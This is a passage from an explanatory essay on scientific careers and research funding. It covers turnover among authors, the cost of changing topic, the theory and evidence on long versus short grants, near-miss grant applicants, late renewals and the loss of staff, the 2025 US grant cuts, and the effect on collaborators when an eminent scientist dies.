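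Larger teams can also raise the share of transient authors without changing anyone's career. Suppose a field has 10 senior scientists and 30 assistants who each stay for a year. If papers name only 5 of the assistants as authors, a third of the field's 15 authors are transient. If papers later name all 30, the transient share rises to three-quarters of 40 authors. The growing share of authors who never lead a paper is especially open to this explanation, because a paper with eight authors has more supporting places than a paper with two. *Task specialization across research careers* reports that scientists in supporting roles tend to have shorter careers than leaders and specialists, so adding supporting authors would probably lower the half-life too.

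This can't be the whole explanation. *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics* covers a field with small teams, and counts as dropouts only people who published for at least five years and then stopped within ten years of their first paper. The share of dropouts has risen over recent decades among both men and women, and is higher among women. Few of these people can have been assistants whom an earlier generation would have left off the author list. Together with the results for theoretical physics, this is fairly good evidence that publishing careers have become shorter in at least some fields.

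### Leaving a topic without leaving research

Many people who disappear from one field's records are publishing in another. In *TeamTree analysis*, Pfrieger (2021) examined the last authors of roughly 17,000 papers on the circadian clock, the body's internal timekeeper. In biomedicine, the last author is usually the person most responsible for the research. About 70% of the 6,708 last authors held that position on only one of the papers. Few of them are likely to have left science after a single paper, so most had probably collaborated on one clock project or tried the topic and moved on. The 30% who returned were last authors on nearly three-quarters of the papers, so a field can have high turnover while a minority lead most of its research.

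In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hill and colleagues found that the impact of papers fell steeply as researchers moved further from their earlier work. They measured this distance by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same researcher's earlier papers, on a scale from 0 for an identical mix to 1 for no overlap. They found the same pattern in patents.

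*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty for changing discipline even among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little expertise, reputation or professional network to lose. Losing these may therefore not fully explain why established scientists who move do worse. Applicants who wanted to change discipline were less likely to be admitted, although a recommendation from somebody who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. This suggests that admissions committees were not simply prejudiced against outsiders, because in that case we would expect the few they admitted to do better than average.

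A penalty on each move doesn't mean that researchers should never change topic. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied runs of high-impact work in the careers of 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors. For scientists, they measured impact by the citations a paper received in ten years, and sorted each person's papers into topics by the references they shared. They then measured how widely the person's work was spread:

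H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_m log p_m) / log n

Here p₁ is the share of papers on the first topic, m is the number of topics and n is the number of papers. A scientist who writes eight papers on one topic has an H of 0. If the eight papers cover four topics equally, H is log 4 / log 8, or 0.67, and if each paper has its own topic, H is 1.

H was unusually high before a run of high-impact work began and unusually low during it. The chemist John Fenn, for example, had an H of 0.55 while he worked on a range of subjects and 0.25 once he concentrated on electrospray ionization, which won him a Nobel Prize. Scientists who explored several topics and then concentrated on one were 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin a high-impact run. If the baseline chance were 10%, that would raise it to about 12%. Exploring without then concentrating, or concentrating without exploring first,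 was associated with a lower chance than the baseline.

Liu and colleagues adjusted for career stage and the impact of each person's work, but the direction of cause is still uncertain. Success could produce the concentration, because a researcher who makes a discovery has good reason to stay with it. Even so, the result shows how short projects on different topics could be useful, if they help a researcher find a promising question and the researcher then has the time and money to stay with it.

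### What turnover could do to cumulative research

High turnover leaves a field with fewer experienced people. Suppose a field stays the same size and its members leave at a constant rate. If half of each entering group leaves within 35 years, about 82% of the field's members at any time would have at least ten years' experience, compared with 25% if half leaves within 5 years. When people leave, whether by choice or because a grant has lapsed, they may take unwritten know-how with them and abandon questions that nobody else is ready to take up. The loss is smaller if mostly assistants leave and the people directing the work stay.

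Turnover also makes room for newcomers, who may question what established researchers take for granted. People who leave can carry methods to other fields or to companies. Ioannidis and colleagues note that if funders gave more support to the continuously publishing core, they would favour people who already produce highly cited work, but could concentrate research further in established and conforming lines. They suggest instead giving more people, especially younger ones, the chance to build a continuous career.

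Career records show how long people publish, and some studies measure what happens to people who change topic. Neither measures how many research lines ended because someone left, how much know-how was lost, or whether newcomers' ideas made up for the loss. Milojević and colleagues say in their reply that other work is needed to find out how these career changes affect scientific progress.

Berkes, Milojević and colleagues followed 154,021 people who received biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. Among the 1% whose early papers drew on the widest mix of disciplines, half had stopped publishing within about 8 years, compared with more than 20 years for moderately interdisciplinary researchers. This left fewer people who could train others to work across disciplines. Interdisciplinary research still grew, because researchers who started in a single discipline broadened their work over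 their careers.

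## Comparisons of long and short grants

A researcher who tries several topics before settling on one needs funding that outlasts the search, but grants are often short. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports that the median grant at about 150 of the largest US research universities was worth $300,000 and lasted three years. Some funders think longer grants would produce bolder research. *Nature* reported that in 2017 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research, extended its grants from five years to seven so that researchers could take more risk.

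### Why exploration needs time and tolerance for failure

The economic theory behind this view comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011). Manso had managers and employees in mind, but grant holders face a similar choice between a conventional method and a new one. In the model, a person works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability p. The new method has an unknown chance of success, which the person initially estimates at q₀, lower than p. After one success with the new method, the person raises the estimate to q₁, higher than p.

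With only one period left, the person should use the conventional method. With two, it may pay to try the new method first, keep it if it works and go back to the conventional one if it fails. This gives more expected successes when

q₀ > p − p(q₁ − p) / (1 + q₁ − p)

The amount subtracted from p is the first-period loss that the person should accept in return for information. Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to work 90% of the time or never. Then q₀ is 0.45 and q₁ is 0.9. The new method is worth trying because q₀ is above the threshold of 0.36. Trying it raises the expected number of successes over the two periods from 1 to 1.13.

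The same reasoning gives a minimum grant length for exploring to be worthwhile. Suppose safe work yields one result a year. Exploring yields nothing for two years, then four results a year with probability 0.3 and one a year otherwise, which averages 1.9. Over a grant of T years, safe work yields T results and exploring yields an expected 1.9(T − 2), so exploring yields more on average only if the grant is longer than about 4.2 years.

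| Length of grant | Results from safe work | Exploring, if the idea fails | Exploring, if it works | Exploring, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 4 years | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 5 years | 5 | 3 | 12 | 5.7 |
| 7 years | 7 | 5 | 20 | 9.5 |

Even with a seven-year grant, 70% of explorers produce fewer results than they would have from safe work. A funder that penalises them for this will discourage exploration however long its grants are.

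The rule for renewal can therefore matter as much as the length. Suppose a funder offers a three-year grant that it can renew for another three years. If renewal is automatic, exploring yields an average of 7.6 results over six years, compared with 6 for safe work. But if the funder renews only grants that have produced at least three results, explorers whose ideas fail lose the renewal, and the average for exploring falls to 5.5. Safe work is then the better choice, although the maximum length is still six years.

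Manso also considers how to pay someone who might shirk, when the employer sees the results but not the method. The best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for success in the first period, because the conventional method is more likely to produce it. The contract pays for success in the second period, and also for failure in the first if that is good evidence that the person tried something new. A series of short contracts works as well as one long contract for conventional work, but for exploration it costs more and sometimes cannot work, because the employer has to reward each period on its own results. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also makes the conventional method more attractive, so it can help or hurt exploration.

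These results assume that people dislike effort and respond mainly to pay. Scientists who pursue ideas out of curiosity may need less encouragement, but they still need a salary while they do it.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could keep to a known strategy or look for a better one. Those who were rewarded for later success and not penalized for early failure innovated more and performed better than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. This is good evidence that the timing of rewards affects exploration, but the experiment doesn't test the effect of grant length, because everyone ran the stand for the same number of rounds.

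### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH-funded scientists

The best-known evidence from real research comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares HHMI investigators with scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI supports chosen scientists for long periods and lets them change direction. The NIH mostly funds specific proposals and reviews them more often.

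HHMI selects people who are already very successful, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would be uninformative. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving the most weight to those whose records most resembled the HHMI group's. They used a difference-in-differences design to measure the effect of an HHMI appointment.

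Appointment as an HHMI investigator increased a scientist's publications by an estimated 40% and roughly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. HHMI investigators also published about a third more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. The keywords on their papers changed more, which suggests they moved to new topics.

Azoulay and colleagues interpret the extra failures as a sign of greater risk-taking. If HHMI had simply picked scientists who were about to do well, one might expect more successes but not more failures. However, total papers rose by about the same percentage as failures, so the share that failed barely changed. The growth in highly cited papers and the change in topics are better evidence of exploration.

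The blog Nintil calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. HHMI's selectors may have seen promise that did not yet show in publication records, and weighting by those records could not correct for that. Nintil also doubts that the model would work on a larger scale, because HHMI funds a narrow elite, and notes that Azoulay is unsure whether it would.

Even if the whole effect is real, it combines the effects of several differences. HHMI's support lasts much longer than one grant. In 2013, the NIH official James Anderson reported that HHMI reappointed 80% of its investigators after five years and that they stayed for an average of 15 years (*Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program‐DP1*, a presentation on an NIH award that also funds individual scientists). Investigators also received about $600,000 a year in direct costs, plus their salary and equipment. The money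 could explain some of the additional papers even if scientists didn't change how they chose problems.

HHMI's reviewers also give investigators detailed feedback and treat them leniently at the first review. In the renewal example above, leniency alone made exploring worthwhile. Feedback could help scientists abandon bad ideas sooner, and it is essential for exploration in Manso's theory. A funder could adopt either practice without lengthening its grants.

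HHMI's prestige may increase citations even if the research stays the same. Bob Grant, writing in The Scientist, describes a study of papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. Citations to these papers rose after the appointment, and the increase was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals. It was also larger for younger scientists with less established reputations. Better research cannot explain the increase, because the papers were already in print. The effect was modest on average, so prestige probably accounts for only a small part of the doubling in highly cited papers.

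It is hard to separate these influences by looking at other grants, because there are few small, long grants to compare with small, short ones. Myers and Tham examined 222,041 grants from 2000 to 2012 and found that each additional year was associated with about $500,000 more in total funding. Grants of more than six years were very rare, and fewer than 1.5% were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million.

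### Choices under hypothetical grants

Myers and Tham separated the effect of a grant's length from that of its size by asking professors about hypothetical grants. Between October 2022 and March 2023 they surveyed researchers at the same 150 or so universities, and 4,175 gave usable answers. Each professor considered a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million that lasted between two and ten years, with the size and length chosen at random. From a list of five changes the grant might allow them to make, each professor then picked the two most important.

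The table shows how often professors picked each change, as a percentage, and how much doubling the grant's length or size altered that percentage. The effects of doubling are calculated from Myers and Tham's estimates.

| Change in research | Professors who picked it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 points | +1.8 points |
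| Riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Faster work | 36% | −3.9 points | −1.7 points |
| Projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 points | −1.1 points |
| Greater accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 points | −0.2 points |

Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but on average had no clear effect on their willingness to take risks. The effect of doubling a grant's length on the choice of riskier projects was about seven points higher for tenured professors than for the others. Because 59% of the sample had tenure and the average effect was under one point, this implies a rise of about four points for tenured professors and a fall of about three for the others. These figures are rough because the estimated gap adjusts for other differences between the groups. A longer grant may do little for professors whose tenure decision comes before the grant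 ends.

Larger grants seemed to lead professors to expand existing projects instead of starting new ones. Myers and Tham point out that this resembles Wu and colleagues' finding that small teams are more disruptive, if small teams also have less money. But after they corrected for running ten tests, the effect on new directions was no longer statistically significant. Only the effects of length and money on speed, and of money on ongoing projects, were still significant.

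These effects are all small. Funders rarely double their grants, and Myers and Tham calculate that more realistic changes of 15–30% would shift the choice of strategy by only one or two percentage points. They conclude that a grant's design probably matters more for who applies than for what the winners do.

In a second exercise they asked professors how much money they would give up for a longer grant. They assumed that the value of a grant of A dollars over D years is proportional to

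A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

A higher γ means money matters more relative to grant length. The estimate was 0.77, so a 1% increase in money was worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in length. A professor with this preference would accept as little as about $406,000 over six years in place of $500,000 over three. At the average grant size in the survey, an additional year was worth about $57,000.

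From 2015, a real NIH programme, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, gave scientists funding for about 30% longer but 10–20% less money over that time. The average professor, with a γ of 0.77, would accept a cut of only about 7.5% for the extra time. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared that they would have to lay people off.

The survey's obvious weakness is that nobody had to act on their answers. Only 3.3% of the people contacted completed it. Myers and Tham found that respondents resembled the rest in funding and publications, and used randomly assigned reminders and rewards to adjust for less visible differences. They also checked reported salaries against public records and found close agreement. Still, a professor can report their salary accurately and be wrong about how they would use a ten-year grant. Respondents also had to pick exactly two changes,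 so a longer grant could make a professor more willing to do several things on the list without affecting their answer.

The imaginary grant was also an unexpected addition to what professors already had. On average, they could count on about $431,000 over the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. Many of them could continue their research after the grant ended, so the results provide little evidence about researchers whose whole job depends on one grant.

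### Other evidence on length

*In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, by Michael Lauer, then the NIH's deputy director for extramural research, says that a grant's length predicts its outcome at least as well as its size. In 2015, 80% of new R01s, the NIH's standard project grants, ran for four or five years. Of the projects that asked for five years, 31% received only four, with reduced funding. But expert reviewers set the length and may have given better proposals more time. The same kind of selection makes extended projects look successful.

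Mathematica's *National Science Foundation Report on Efficiency of Grant Size and Duration* surveyed researchers and institutions that received grants in the 2001 financial year. It concluded that longer awards would improve continuity and avoid disruption. Grantees are well placed to know how an interruption affects their laboratory, but less able to judge whether the field would do better if the same money supported other people. They also stand to benefit from longer awards.

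### Funding people and concentrating money

The HHMI comparison is often cited as evidence for funding people instead of projects. The NIH tried a similar approach with the Pioneer Award, which it introduced in 2004 for research that departed substantially from earlier work. Applicants wrote a five-page essay and did not need preliminary results. Winners received $500,000 a year for five years.

According to Anderson, the NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute to evaluate the first 35 Pioneer Award winners whose awards had ended. The evaluators compared them with R01 holders from similar fields, institutions and career stages. Pioneer Awards produced more papers per grant, but about the same number per dollar, because the R01s in this comparison cost about half as much in total.

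The evaluators also asked 94 experts to rate up to five of each scientist's most important papers, without telling them how the work was funded. The experts judged the Pioneer research more innovative and more influential. Their ratings are better evidence of originality than a citation count, but rating only the top papers favours larger grants, because a scientist with twenty papers to choose from will usually have a better top five than one with ten, even if the average quality is the same. Anderson acknowledges that the extra money, as well as the greater freedom, could explain the difference.

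The comparison with 39 HHMI investigators is more useful for judging grant length, because both programmes fund people generously. HHMI support is renewable and often lasts well over a decade, while the Pioneer Award ends after five years. The experts found no clear difference between the groups in innovation or impact. This is weak evidence that five years may be enough for original work if the scientist has enough money and freedom. With so few scientists, the evaluators could easily have missed a difference. The programmes also differed in more than length, because HHMI did not require its investigators to start something new.

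A funder also has to decide how many people to support. The $87.5 million that paid for the 35 Pioneer Awards would have paid for about 85 ordinary R01s. If papers per dollar are the same, the choice has little effect on the number of papers. The effect on breakthroughs depends on whether a scientist with 2.4 times as much money is more or less than 2.4 times as likely to make one. Large grants are better when a project needs expensive equipment or a full-time specialist before it can produce anything. If the first few months of work can show whether an idea is promising, small grants are better because they let the funder try more ideas.

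The evaluators compared the Pioneer Awards with 30 randomly selected sets of R01s of similar total cost. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concentrating money, because the NIH chose the Pioneer winners partly for their past achievements, while the random sets contained ordinary grant holders. A better test would be to randomly offer smaller awards to some of the applicants who qualified for a large one, and use the savings to fund more people.

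### Projects shorter than a year

Nearly all this evidence compares periods of years. The hypothetical grants lasted at least two years, the Pioneer Awards lasted five, and most R01s in 2015 lasted four or five. None of these studies covers projects of three to six months, and the survey results are not a safe guide to them, because a three-month grant differs from a two-year one in more than length. For example, few people would move to another city or hire a technician for three months.

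The theory can apply to projects of any length, because how long a project must be for exploring to be worthwhile depends on how quickly a researcher finds out whether an idea works. If the exploration in the earlier example took two months instead of two years, and the results then came monthly, exploring would be worthwhile in any project longer than about 4.2 months. A programmer who can test an idea overnight may learn more in three months than a biologist who has to breed mice does in two years.

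Some preparation takes as long for a short project as for a long one. If the researcher needs a month to learn the tools before starting work, the minimum rises to about 5.2 months. The same month would hardly matter in a five-year grant. A researcher who continues on the same question in the next project has to learn the tools only once, and has longer to use whatever the first project found.

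## Grant cut-offs and gaps in funding

A researcher can stay on one question only if the next grant arrives on time. A newcomer who fails to get a first grant may not have a laboratory yet, so the main loss is work that never starts. An established scientist who fails to get a renewal may have to lay off staff. If the renewal is late, staff may leave for other jobs during the funding gap.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

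Several studies of grants use a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. The design fails if a panel can adjust scores to get its favourites funded, so researchers check for an unusual number of scores just above the cut-off and for differences between the two groups that predate the decision. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 11 characteristics of applicants just above and just below the NIH's funding line, including earlier papers, citations and the standing of their institutions, and found no significant differences.

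The funder must also follow the scores fairly closely. NIH officials sometimes fund an application below the line or pass over one above it. Comparing funded with unfunded applicants would then mix the effect of the money with the officials' judgement. Researchers instead compare everyone just above the line with everyone just below it, and adjust for how much the line changed the chance of funding:

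effect of a grant = (Y_above − Y_below) / (F_above − F_below)

Here Y is the average outcome on each side of the line and F is the share of applicants on that side who got the grant. Suppose that 90% of applicants just above the line get grants and the group publishes an average of 14.7 papers, while 20% of those just below get grants and that group averages 14.0. Dividing the gap of 0.7 papers by the difference of 0.7 in the share funded gives an estimated effect of one paper per grant. If the funder had followed the scores so loosely that the shares were 60% and 50%, dividing by 0.1 would multiply any chance error in the gap by ten.

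Even an accurate estimate of a grant's effect is a poor guide to what would happen if a funder rejected its best applicants or closed the whole programme, because the estimate is based only on applicants near the funding cut-off.

### How rejected applicants keep publishing

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all R01 applications between 1980 and 2000. It estimated that winning a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. That implies that the same scientists would have published about 14 papers without the grant. Ordinary regressions gave this result, and so did instrumental-variable estimates, which use the same reasoning as the formula above.

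Jacob and Lefgren suggest that research funding is a competitive market, in which a scientist who loses an NIH grant moves to another source of money. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that $1.7 million buys one paper. If a rejected applicant raises $1.4 million elsewhere, the comparison measures the effect of only the remaining $300,000. If that $1.4 million came from a charity with a fixed budget, somebody else went without it, and the estimate also leaves out the papers that person would have written. NIH money could therefore have a much larger effect on research as a whole than on the applicant.

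Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that the NIH itself often supplied the replacement money. In their sample of junior scientists, an R01 averaged $1.3 million over five years. Applicants who narrowly missed one but stayed in the NIH system received only $0.29 million less from the NIH over those years than narrow winners did, and about the same amount over the next five. They did not get more than the winners from other funders. Established scientists, whom Jacob and Lefgren also included, may have had better access to money from outside the NIH.

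### Narrow winners and their later grants

A grant decision can matter to an applicant even if it has little effect on their papers. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who have recently finished a PhD. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success.) They compared applicants one or two ranks above the funding line with those just as close below it. The funder follows its rankings strictly, so they did not need to adjust for out-of-order funding.

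| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Won one, among those who applied | 25% | 44% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

The figures for those who applied follow from the two rows above them. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more from the main Dutch and European grant competitions than the narrow losers, excluding the Veni itself. Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such difference, which is good evidence that the Veni caused the winners' advantage.

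Much of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. If they had applied as often as the winners, and succeeded as often as the losers who did apply, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. That accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the losers and the winners, 26% of whom won one. If we first give the losers the winners' success rate instead, applications account for about half the gap. Bol and colleagues found that losers were no more likely than winners to have left academia or moved abroad, so most of those who stopped applying had decided not to compete.

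The winners' higher success rate does not seem to come from better research. Publications, citations and the h-index rose with applicants' rank but did not jump at the funding cut-off. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality, or the grant may have given winners time to write a stronger second proposal. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of applicants in the United Kingdom, also found that winners later received more research income, but it found no other overall difference in academic output. Women who won did, however, improve their citations and their influence in their field compared with women who did not win.

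### Near misses who stayed

Wang and colleagues followed 561 narrow winners and 623 near-miss applicants for R01s between 1990 and 2005, all of whom had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss applicants' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The gap was similar in the next five years.

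However, near-miss applicants were about 11 percentage points less likely than narrow winners to still be active in the NIH system in the year after the decision. Using a regression discontinuity, Wang and colleagues estimated that a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Some of these people may have continued their research with other funders, so these figures do not measure how many left science.

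Departures can raise a group's average without anyone improving. Suppose ten researchers have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 hits, averaging 5.5. If the researcher with one hit leaves, the other nine average 6. Narrowly missing a grant could have this effect by driving out the weaker applicants, while the weaker winners stay because they have funding.

Wang and colleagues corrected for this by removing narrow winners from their data until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest hits and the most papers, because this raises the remaining winners' hit rate as much as possible. In the example, if a second group of ten started with the same numbers of hits but lost nobody, removing its lowest member would raise its average to 6 and close the gap. In the real data, the odds that a paper was a hit were still 17% higher for near-miss applicants after the correction.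 Before it, they were 25% higher in the first five years and 19% higher in the next five.

This is a severe test, because it assumes that the additional people who left would have been the worst performers. The near-miss applicants and narrow winners who stayed had looked alike before the decision, which suggests that weaker applicants were not especially likely to leave. The result also held when the comparison included only papers the scientists had led, so the near-miss group had not simply joined better teams.

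Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the evidence that failure improved anyone's work is weaker than it looks. The tests on hit rates treat each paper as a separate observation, even though one scientist may have written dozens, so chance differences look more significant than they are. The regression discontinuity estimates also favour the near-miss group, by 6.1% in the chance of a hit paper and 34% in citations per paper, but their p-values were 0.041 and 0.046, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

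The result also doesn't justify rejecting more people. Suppose that 90 of 100 narrow winners and 78 of 100 near-miss applicants stay, and that each writes 20 papers in five years. At the hit rates Wang and colleagues found, the winners would produce about 239 hits and the near-miss group about 251. If only 60 winners and 48 near-miss applicants stayed, the totals would be about 160 and 155. In both cases, the near-miss group's higher hit rate roughly offsets its greater loss of people.

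### What happens to a laboratory when renewal is late

The applicants in these studies were mostly competing to start or expand their research. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) studied laboratories that already had an R01 and were waiting for its renewal. All of them eventually got the money, so the study provides no direct evidence about missed renewals, which are probably more damaging than delays.

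Tham used transaction records from 31 US universities to measure laboratories' monthly spending. Tham counted a renewal as interrupted if it came more than 30 days after the old grant ended, which happened to just over 20% of grants in the sample. Tham then used a difference-in-differences design to compare interrupted laboratories with those whose grants were renewed on time.

Late renewals at the NIH are not random, and the agency may process the best projects faster. But many delays begin with the federal budget, and NIH institutes respond differently to budget trouble. In the 1996 fiscal year, when the government shut down twice, more than 40% of renewals at the National Cancer Institute were late, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Whether a renewal is late therefore often depends on which institute handles the grant.

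In laboratories with only one R01 grant, an interruption in funding cut spending by 52% between three months before the grant ended and twelve months after. In the worst month, these laboratories spent 96% less than uninterrupted laboratories. Part of this gap arises because uninterrupted laboratories that know their renewal is coming can start spending some of the money up to 90 days early. Still, spending took about nine months from the end of the old grant to recover.

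In the month after the grant ended, interrupted laboratories with one R01 paid 87% fewer people from their NIH grants. Some of the people dropped from the grants may have kept their jobs on university money, which the records leave out. A university administrator told Tham that it was easier to get internal funds for essentials such as live animals than for people. Graduate students might find another supervisor or teach for a while, but postdocs would have to find a new job.

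Outcomes a year later fit this account. Among staff from laboratories with one R01, an interruption lowered the chance of being on any grant's payroll by 13 percentage points for postgraduate researchers, 6 for graduate students and 5 for research staff. These estimates are rough because only 72 interrupted renewals were in these laboratories.

### Who leaves research jobs

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payments to US earnings and tax records to find out where people went. It followed about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each had one R01, again comparing laboratories whose grants were renewed late with those renewed on time.

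A funding interruption of more than 30 days raised the chance that a person was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%. The rise was 6.1 points for trainees (graduate students and postdocs) and about zero for faculty. The faculty who decide whether to wait for a renewal therefore have less to lose from the wait than their trainees do.

Using census records, Tham and colleagues estimated that about half of the people who left US employment because of interruptions had left the country permanently. Some may have taken research jobs abroad, which would be a loss to their laboratories and to the United States but not necessarily to science.

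A second grant seems to prevent most of this. Tham and colleagues found no effect on employment in laboratories with more than one R01. In the 2023 study, these laboratories kept their spending steady through an interruption, though they still paid 22% fewer people in the month after the grant ended. A laboratory head with another grant can move people onto it until the renewal arrives.

Giving a second grant to a laboratory that now has one might not protect it equally well. Laboratories with several R01s were already larger, with a median of eight employees instead of four, and may also have had more help from their universities. A funder could offer similar protection more cheaply by deciding on renewals earlier or by paying salaries during the gap.

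### Why papers barely change when staff leave

Tham also looked for an effect on publications in a larger sample of about 22,000 renewals. For laboratories with one R01, he estimated a 0.2% increase in the number of papers, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The estimates for citation-weighted papers and for laboratories with more grants were also close to zero.

Taken at face value, this makes an average fall of more than about 3% unlikely, but Tham considers the estimates too imprecise to show whether interruptions affect output. The estimate covers the five years after an interruption, so a brief drop would be hard to see. If output fell 10% in one year and then recovered fully, the five-year average would fall by only 2%. Papers can also take years to appear, which spreads the effect of a gap over a longer period, and a scientist who cannot pay for new experiments can still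 write up finished ones.

Losses that affect only a few laboratories are also hard to see in the average. The 2024 study had about seven people per laboratory, so a rise of 3 percentage points in the chance of leaving means roughly one additional departure for every five interrupted laboratories. Suppose 100 interrupted laboratories each publish five papers a year, and 20 of them lose a postdoc who would have added half a paper a year. Total output falls by 2%, from 500 papers to 490, a drop that could easily go undetected in Tham's data even though the interruption may have ended the research careers of 20 postdocs.

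Publication counts for laboratory heads don't include the research that people who leave would have done later. If a graduate student leaves the country and gives up research, the papers she would have written in her own laboratory ten years later don't appear in anyone's count. Her former laboratory head may by then have hired someone else and be publishing as much as before. The findings on papers and on jobs can therefore both be correct.

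### The US cuts of 2025

In 2025 the US government cancelled many research grants before their end dates, and the NIH also made fewer new awards. According to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a think-tank report, the NIH issued 12,588 grants that year, about 22% fewer than its 2015 to 2024 average of 16,099 a year. The agency awarded 1,319 (24%) fewer R01s than expected and funded fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016.

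These figures count awards and do not measure how the cuts or cancellations affected staff or output. They may also overstate the loss of money, because a funder that pays for several years of a grant at once can make fewer awards from the same budget.

Studies of narrow misses and late renewals probably understate the harm from cuts on this scale. In an ordinary year, an applicant who just misses an R01 can reapply to the NIH or look elsewhere, and the small effect on papers that Jacob and Lefgren found depends on such applicants getting other funding. When the NIH makes about 3,500 fewer awards, far more scientists need replacement funding at once, and other funders are unlikely to have enough for all of them. A second R01 also protects a laboratory less if the NIH can cancel both. A cancellation can leave a laboratory without funding for much longer than a late renewal does, so its head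 has less reason to ask a postdoc to wait.

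## Deaths and departures of collaborators

When a grant runs late and a postdoc leaves, the laboratory loses both money and a colleague, so its later results don't isolate the effect of losing the colleague. Ordinary departures are also hard to interpret. People often leave a team because its work is going badly, and if those who stay then publish less, the existing trouble may have caused both the departure and the decline.

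An unexpected death or a dismissal on racial or political grounds breaks up a team for reasons unrelated to how its work was going, so researchers can study both with a difference-in-differences design.

### What collaborators lose

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 5,267 co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. The scientists were all still active in research, and none was older than 67. The co-authors held faculty posts at US medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of them with someone of similar career age and publication record who had worked with an eminent scientist who did not die.

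After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. Some of this loss was papers they would have written with the person who died, but the fall was still about 5% when Azoulay and colleagues left out all papers co-written with that person. The gap took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of closing, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

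Few of these deaths interrupted a joint project. On average, the pairs had written just under three papers together, the last about nine years before the death. Output did not fall significantly more among frequent and recent collaborators than among the rest. Working on similar topics seemed to matter more. The regression estimates imply that output fell by about 17% among the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the dead scientist's, compared with 6.5% among the others, though this difference was only just statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors lost a source of ideas. Their study is therefore better evidence about the value of a leading scientist than about the harm done by splitting up a working team.

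Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, come closer to measuring that loss because they studied ordinary inventors. They used US patent and tax records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor who had the same year of birth and number of patent applications, and assigned the living inventor an imaginary death in the same year. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the inventors who died with 13,350 co-inventors of their living matches.

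Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year, and their citation-weighted patents were 15% lower. The tax records don't include the cause of death, so some of the inventors who died may have been ill for years. But the survivors and the comparison group had followed similar trends before the death, and the results held when Jaravel and colleagues excluded inventors who had ever claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses.

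A death ends all contact, but a colleague who changes jobs can still answer questions or work on a joint paper. Both studies therefore probably overstate the harm from an ordinary departure.

### Whether a partner can be replaced

Jaravel and colleagues tested whether the loss came from disruption at the deceased inventor's company rather than from the end of a partnership. They looked at inventors who had worked for the same employer as the deceased but had never patented with them. These coworkers lost nothing, and their patenting rose slightly. Co-inventors lost about as much as other co-inventors did when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company.

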